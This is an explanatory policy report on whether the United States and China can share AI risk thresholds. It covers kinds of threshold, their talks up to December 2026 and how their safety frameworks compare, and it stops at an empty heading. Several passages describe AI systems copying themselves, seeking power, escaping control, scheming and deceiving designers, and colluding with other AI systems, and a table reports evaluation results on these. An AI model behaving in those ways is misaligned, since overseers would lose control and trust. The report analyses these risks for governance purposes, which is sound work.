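# International cooperation on AI risk thresholds: the United States, China and limits on biological and other AI dangers

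## What is an AI risk threshold, and what would sharing one involve?

An AI risk threshold is a line that a government or company draws in advance, beyond which it considers an AI system too dangerous to train, release or leave unreported until someone takes further steps. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades. They became a common policy tool in AI after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on thresholds there, and 16 AI developers signed a set of commitments. The developers promised to set out the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable.

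The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and both governments worry about some of what those models might do. Both fear misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping urging countries in July to keep AI "always under human control". In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted both sides to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are" and suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as candidates, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

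Two rivals that fear the same sort of AI system may still disagree about where the danger begins. To share a threshold, they would have to choose what to measure and the level at which to stop, and then accept someone's measurement.

### Five kinds of line

People often use "risk threshold" for any line of this sort. Strictly, it means a level of expected harm, set in advance, above which an activity is unacceptable without further safeguards. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are attractive because they directly address harm, which is what people care about. They also let a regulator compare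 a cyber risk with a biological one in the same units, and they commit a company to a limit before it has a product it badly wants to sell.

AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few past accidents, so estimators rely on risk models and expert judgement, and a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one could block a release. The OECD summarised a discussion at the Paris AI summit in an article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair point, although a general-purpose model has far more uses than a reactor.

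A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes a threshold for biology that a model would cross if a controlled trial found that its help enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus. This kind of threshold is much easier to check than a risk estimate because a tester can run a trial. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, their access to the model and how well society has prepared. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the published capability thresholds of leading developers differ substantially, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a given model has crossed one.

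Compute thresholds are a cruder measure, applying rules above a set amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The United States had a reporting rule at 10^26 until President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Developers can forecast how much computation a training run will need before it begins, so compute thresholds can warn regulators earlier than any other kind. But training computation is a poor measure of danger, and the capability it corresponds to changes over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi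 and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, who disagreed about how much weight to give compute but widely agreed that nobody should use it alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

A notification threshold applies to events. It is how serious an incident must be before one country expects a warning from the other. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the United States proposed an alert system in September 2026 for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work. Much of the appeal of a notification threshold is that neither country has to slow down or give anything up. But it applies only after something has gone wrong, and the country that had the accident is the first to judge how serious it was.

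Finally, a red line rules out a capability or use altogether, whatever the safeguards. Bessent described one in November 2026, when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments can apply such a rule without estimating a probability or arguing about whether a safeguard is good enough, but they have to agree on what its words mean. "Major" and "involved" could each mean several things, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, so there is no text to clarify them. Governments will also tend to accept red lines most readily on things they did not want to do anyway.

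### One limit, two estimates

Suppose a model raises the annual chance of an event that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. The model would cause no such deaths in almost every year, but would cause a million about once in ten thousand years.

Suppose both governments adopt the same limit, say 50 expected deaths a year. American analysts estimate the added chance at 0.01%, which gives 100 expected deaths, so they hold the model back. Chinese analysts estimate 0.001% for the same model, which gives 10, and approve it. The countries' roles could be reversed. Both governments have complied with the agreement, but it has achieved very little.

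A tenfold gap is modest in this field. Righetti estimated how many deaths to expect from epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups start deliberately. His estimate rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000 if AI passed his proposed capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, and it reflects only one careful analyst's uncertainty about his own model. Different groups of forecasters can be nearly as far apart. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two figures for the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction. One, 0.0002%, fits the views of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The other, 0.0228%, fits the views of specialists in the subject and is more than a hundred times higher, even though the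 two groups are not geopolitical rivals.

Shared evidence seems to reduce disagreement about risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw each other's predictions and the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the United States and China to exchange test data. But the forecasters had no particular reason to distrust the trial, whereas a Chinese ministry might have reason to distrust an American one.

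Countries could also disagree about the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of what regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British authority treated a yearly chance of one in ten thousand as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a billion. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though both countries are friendly European democracies regulating familiar hazards.

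A threshold also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. For dangers that existed before AI, it usually makes sense to count only the risk that a model adds. But if the baseline includes rivals' models, each developer can call its own contribution small, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. Governments could reason in the same way. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make this reasoning more tempting, because nobody can recall the copies and the baseline never goes back down.

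For these reasons, people who set thresholds mostly define them in terms of capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much expected harm is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow, and uses it to find the capability level at which expected harm would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and everyday decisions depend mainly on it.

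The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* illustrates why this is easier to agree on. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the institute and its partner SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. People could dispute the risk estimates for years, but they can check whether a model matches the virologists by running the test.

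Two governments could therefore agree on a test and a score without agreeing on a number of deaths, but their disagreement about deaths would still lead them to argue over where to set the score. This method also doesn't suit every danger. Anterola and colleagues derive their proposed common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm, but for AI that automates AI research they use the observed rate of AI progress instead.

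### Four degrees of sharing

Sharing a threshold can mean anything from using the same words to letting inspectors in. It helps to separate four degrees.

1. A common vocabulary: both governments mean the same thing by their terms, and commit themselves to nothing more.
2. Parallel national thresholds: each government sets its own line for its own reasons and tells the other about it.
3. One jointly defined threshold: both governments adopt the same line in the same text.
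4. A joint threshold with verification: each government can also check that the other is keeping to it.

Sharing a threshold would involve agreeing on what terms mean. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced the same new dialogue in nearly the same sentence, but the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve it for systems far beyond human ability, which could cause confusion. Schuett and colleagues note that usage varies even among practitioners, some of whom use "capability threshold" for an ability paired with its required safeguards and others for the ability alone. Differences in purpose do more damage than differences in vocabulary.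 When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

Parallel thresholds require the two governments to agree on little more than wording. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at Carnegie. They cite as a precedent the 2024 affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader's restraint depended on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an arrangement can survive considerable distrust, but either government can change its own threshold without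 breaking a promise, and the two thresholds may differ widely from the start. A pathogen made with help from the more loosely governed model could spread to both countries.

For a joint capability threshold, the governments would have to name the same ability, test for it in the same way and settle on the same score, and presumably also on what happens when a model reaches it. Whether they should try this soon is in dispute. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines around biosecurity and AI-enabled cyber operations, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander think that exceeds what anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They would have technical experts swap methods first, and leave red lines until a period of confidence-building has restored some trust. (A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline, that reduces misreading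 without limiting anyone's forces or technology.)

Their caution seems right for limits on what a country may build, but less so for a notification threshold. That kind of threshold works properly only if the two governments define it together, because an alert channel is not much use when they disagree about what should trigger an alert. The kind of threshold therefore matters as much as the degree of sharing, and a joint rule on warnings could well come before parallel rules on capabilities.

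Verification is the hardest step. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and government authorities can enforce. Within one country, a regulator can verify and enforce thresholds. No authority governs both the United States and China, so enforcement would depend on what each country could detect and how it chose to respond.

### Who would do the agreeing

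Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Bessent leads the Track 1 talks on AI for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads them for China. A finance minister is an odd choice to lead AI talks, but these grew out of trade negotiations that the two men already handled, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, such as academics and former officials. The participants can't bind their governments, so they are freer to try out wording that a government could later adopt or ignore. In one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Western colleagues have signed joint statements on red lines.

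Others would do the technical work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It can make recommendations but cannot block a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Tsinghua University institute. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not, so an American official seeking a counterpart would have to deal with a group of institutes.

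## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have never signed a joint document on AI risk. After each meeting, each government publishes its own account, usually called a readout or a fact sheet, so finding out what they agreed requires comparing the two. A promise that appears in both accounts in similar words is stronger evidence of agreement than one that a single official mentions on television. The record up to December 2026 contains both kinds of promise.

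### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

AI safety became a topic in the leaders' talks on 15 November 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in Woodside, California. Both governments said they would begin official talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese foreign ministry listed them among several areas for dialogue and cooperation.

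Officials then met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement and announced no second session. Their separate accounts partly explain why. The Americans said they had raised misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested sternly against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two teams had also brought different kinds of experts, so a single day of talks was unlikely to produce much.

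In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva session with this result. The session may well have helped bring it about, but the affirmation covers only one military decision, not the wider dangers that the American experts had gone to Geneva to discuss.

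It also leaves many questions open about AI's role in nuclear policy. A president could rely on AI to detect an incoming attack, judge whether the warning was real and draw up the options, and still make the final decision personally. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the same article, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would like the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems and to bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia.

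### The freeze and the Beijing summit

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. Some of the public pressure to resume came from Chinese experts. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

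Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Neither government's readout of the leaders' meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Chinese foreign ministry separately announced that the presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up talks between the governments, but it gave no details of what the talks would cover. On the American side, Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit.

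The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. His remarks could also apply to how the two countries build their own models, which is what most capability thresholds would restrict.

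Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. By July, officials were planning a meeting in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to a Reuters report carried in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### New York and Washington

Bessent and He Lifeng held that meeting in New York in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, so the Geneva session does not count as part of the new series. The meeting took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside discussions of tariff cuts and of new councils on trade and investment. Leaving AI to the trade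 negotiators helps because they meet often and report to leaders who care about the outcome, but a dispute over tariffs could delay talks about pathogens.

The New York session seems to have had little substance. A person involved on the Chinese side said time had been very tight and the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

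Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the fullest written commitments on AI so far. The Chinese government published a list of eight outcomes, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the seventh, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

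The White House's wording on AI is almost identical to China's, which is unusual. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. The Chinese list refers instead to Iran honouring its commitment not to develop one. Since each government apparently felt free to describe the Iran discussion in its own way, the matching AI sentences suggest that officials negotiated them beforehand.

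The two governments' accounts still differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. These differences would matter little if the talks went ahead, though the American wording is easier to satisfy.

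The larger difference is over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use its term, "super intelligence". Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about this, replied that China respected the wording the American side had adopted. This was a polite way of declining to use the term, which did not appear in the Chinese government's own text, published the same weekend.

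Each side also reported things that the other left out. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together to prevent its misuse. Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. He also gave them conflicting accounts of the talks, saying that the leaders had discussed AI at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it, so his remarks are a poor guide to how seriously they discussed it.

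In the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The item doesn't mention AI, but it may matter for military AI. The working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry described those talks as a way to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Military officers are building this channel for emergencies while the Treasury prepares another for AI incidents. Neither government has explained how the two channels would work together if an AI system caused a military emergency.

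Analysts mostly judged the Washington summit to be modest but useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That seems a fair reading of the AI outcomes too, since the leaders created forums where officials might later define a threshold but did not define one themselves.

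### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent came closer to discussing thresholds in a speech in New York on 10 November. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and he repeated that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

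Bessent's remark about testing goes beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. Comparing test methods would be a first step toward a shared capability threshold, but he described only an expectation. He did not say that China had promised to test any model before release, share any results or hold back a model that did badly. Governments can exchange best practices without changing what their companies are allowed to do.

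VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his remarks also left unclear whether the incident channel was operating, seven weeks after the leaders had agreed to create it. A week later, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

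### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The mood was friendly, although the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. According to the Chinese government's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides would draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had made much the same appeal in September.

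The next day, in an interview with the television channel CNBC, Bessent described the understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to The Straits Times, his wording shifted during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and later spoke of human involvement before the launch of any major military operation.

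These would be very different rules. Taken literally, the broadest version would require a person behind every choice an AI system makes in combat, including the split-second ones involved in shooting down a missile. Under the narrowest, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered this question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

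It is also unclear how far China considers itself bound. In its account of Shenzhen, China's foreign ministry mentioned human control over AI in general but set no limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. That is consistent with Bessent's version, since human control of all AI would include military AI. But Xi may instead have repeated his usual formula and the Americans heard something more specific. The White House didn't put the understanding in a written statement either.

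Both governments published the nuclear affirmation they made in Lima in 2024, so China is willing to put this sort of commitment in writing once it has agreed on the wording. Its silence after Shenzhen is therefore some evidence that the two sides had not yet agreed on the wording there. They may do so in the promised action plan. For now, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima one but is a much weaker commitment.

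### After Shenzhen

The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue for November. Four days after Bessent's interview, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. The caption to his article still described the session as due that month. The two sides had settled on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN that again placed the preparations within the trade mechanism.

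Neither government seems to have published an account of that session, and it is unclear whether it took place. If it did not, the official texts would not necessarily show whether the governments had broken a promise. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and on that reading the two governments kept their promise regardless of what happened on the 27th.

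The agenda reported for November shows that the talks are still at an early stage. 玉渊谭天, an account with links to the state broadcaster, put a shared system for classifying and grading AI risks at the top of its list. The two sides would first have to decide what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Any threshold depends on these definitions, and without them there would be little to coordinate. The account does not speak for the negotiators, but it had talked to people close to them.

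Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Neither government appears to have announced that AI will be on the agenda. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

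### What exists, and in what form

The commitments up to 5 December 2026 are as follows.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Both governments' written accounts | How much AI may contribute before the decision |
| A regular AI dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Both governments' written accounts | Agenda, participants and any duty to reach results |
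| A channel for AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Both governments' written accounts | What counts as an incident, and who staffs the channel |
| An action plan for the whole relationship (Shenzhen, November 2026) | The Chinese written account | Whether it will cover AI |
| Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Which models, which tests and what follows from a bad result |
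| Human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's television interview | "Major", "involvement" and whether China accepts the same wording |

Xi's calls for human control over AI in general don't belong in the table, because the Chinese accounts present them as his own proposals to Trump.

Neither government has published an agreed threshold for risk, capability, compute or notification. The incident channel comes closest, because it will need a notification threshold. The Lima affirmation is a real red line, but it restricts what governments may do with nuclear weapons. It would not stop a company in either country from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

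The nuclear affirmation reaches the second degree of the four-degree ladder, which is parallel national limits. The Shenzhen understanding would also reach it if the Chinese government confirmed that understanding in writing. Most proposed thresholds concern dangerous AI models, and for these the two governments have not yet completed the first degree. They have a forum where they could agree on what "major risk" means, but they still use different names for the technology.

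## How far do American and Chinese definitions of dangerous AI already match?

The two governments still use different names for the technology, but organisations in both countries have published long descriptions of what would make an AI system dangerous. Their lists of the worst dangers are very similar. The organisations agree much less on how to tell whether a model has become dangerous, who should judge, and what should happen next.

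The American and Chinese documents are only rough counterparts. In the United States, companies wrote the most detailed definitions, and the federal government keeps its own definition classified. In China, a state standards committee wrote the main document, and a Shanghai laboratory helped write a more technical one.

### The names of the risks

American developers set out their definitions in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will test its most advanced models and what it will do if the tests reveal a serious danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most frameworks cover the same three dangers: chemical,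 biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; advanced cyber capabilities; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

The main Chinese document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's cybersecurity standards body, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The latest, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared nine days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Even before this revision, the framework listed misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical domains, as the Asia Society noted. The new preface adds a warning that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale.

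Since its first version, the Chinese framework has covered loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Much of its account of this risk resembles Anthropic's documents. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape* reports that the 2024 version did not rule out AI one day acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. In the 2026 preface, TC260 writes that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns human control.

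The two countries' definitions are similar partly because their scientists have worked together. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing and signed a statement with five red lines. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things. Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines again in the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes. The repeated call suggests that governments had not acted on the first one.

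*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory in China, also borrowed directly from the American company Anthropic. It proposed early-warning "yellow lines" to complement Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the first of the company frameworks. So the similar vocabulary is good evidence that experts in the two countries read each other's work, but weaker evidence about what their governments would sign.

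Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A major state-affiliated think tank in China gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, with contributors from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Cambridge University, puts crime, unreliable information and failures of critical systems first. It treats catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood.

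Almost everyone counts biological risks among the dangers of AI, but official documents have often neglected them. The American executive order of June 2026 concentrates on cyber capabilities. Concordia AI noted that a Chinese white paper on arms control covered the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other CBRN misuse of AI. This seems to be changing in China, where the AI regulator flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

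Xiao suggests building a common vocabulary from three broad categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Both governments should find this list easier to accept because neither wrote it. The categories are also so broad that accepting them would commit the governments to very little.

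### Each country on the other's list

The Chinese framework covers many things that American safety documents leave out. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, version 3.0 includes unlawful content that threatens the state's ideological security, "information cocoons" in which people see only what suits them, damage to cultural diversity, and the limits that carbon targets place on AI. Political content is already a compliance matter for Chinese companies, because rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

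Version 3.0 also classifies supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, according to OhmyNews. The United States is the obvious example, so if negotiators adopted the Chinese classification unchanged, American officials would be agreeing that their own chip export controls are an AI safety risk.

American policy has an equivalent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Asia Society explains that officials feared foreign adversaries and non-state actors would get round the model's safeguards. On this view, a model is more dangerous when a hostile country can use it, and officials presumably counted China as one.

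The two governments could still agree on a threshold for one hazard, such as AI help with pathogens, without adopting each other's whole list of dangers. But a general agreement on "AI safety" would be a poor starting point, because each side could interpret the phrase to include its complaints about the other.

### Where the companies and the White House draw the line

The definitions match much less closely on threshold levels. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was similar, covering models that could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree make and use CBRN weapons. The companies differed more on cyber, where OpenAI had a formal threshold and Anthropic only committed to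 keeping the subject under review. On autonomy, both focused on models that could speed up AI research.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added a new type, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, called this an improvement but found that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. The April 2026 update was the framework's fourth version in two years, so if two governments copied a company's threshold into an agreement, the company might soon change it.

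The federal threshold is harder to compare with others. Under the June 2026 order, security agencies and CAISI use a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government encourages the developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release. The government has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since publishing the threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace or defend against. But secrecy also prevents Chinese officials from knowing the threshold, so they cannot adopt it.

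The White House also had no plans to publish its wider framework for vetting models before release, Fortune (2026) reported in August, and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The Energy Department's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, which began in April 2024, are top secret. Before American officials could propose a joint capability threshold based on their own work, they would therefore have to declassify some of it or write a separate public test.

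### Red and yellow lines in biology

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American company frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 as a template for other developers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They have since produced version 2.0. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to one. Together they sort models into green, yellow and red zones.

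In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer cannot observe that outcome before releasing a model, so it relies on tests. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge. LAB-Bench covers practical research skills, such as interpreting figures and working with laboratory protocols. If a model stays well below the yellow line, the developer can continue with routine measures. If it approaches that line, the developer should add safeguards and oversight before going further. If it crosses the red line, the framework allows for restrictions on further development or public release.

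In both the Chinese and American approaches, a capability triggers a safeguard. But the Chinese red line is vaguer, because it does not specify how much a model must lower the barriers or for whom. OpenAI and Anthropic at least described the sort of person the model would have to help. American and Chinese evaluators could run the same two tests, get the same scores and still put the model in different zones.

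Shanghai AI Laboratory tried the method on 18 models from both countries in July 2025. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas:

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
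| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between AI systems | No model crossed the red line |

No model crossed a red line in any area. The biological result is the most interesting to compare with American practice. In May 2025, Anthropic had turned on stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's CBRN threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. So three organisations using different tests and wording reached roughly the same judgement within about two months. That is better evidence of a match than any similarity between their documents, although all three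 were uncertain and none had shown that a model had crossed a line.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the 2025 assessment in February to account for rapid gains in capability. In August, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform and that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### The same threshold for open and closed models

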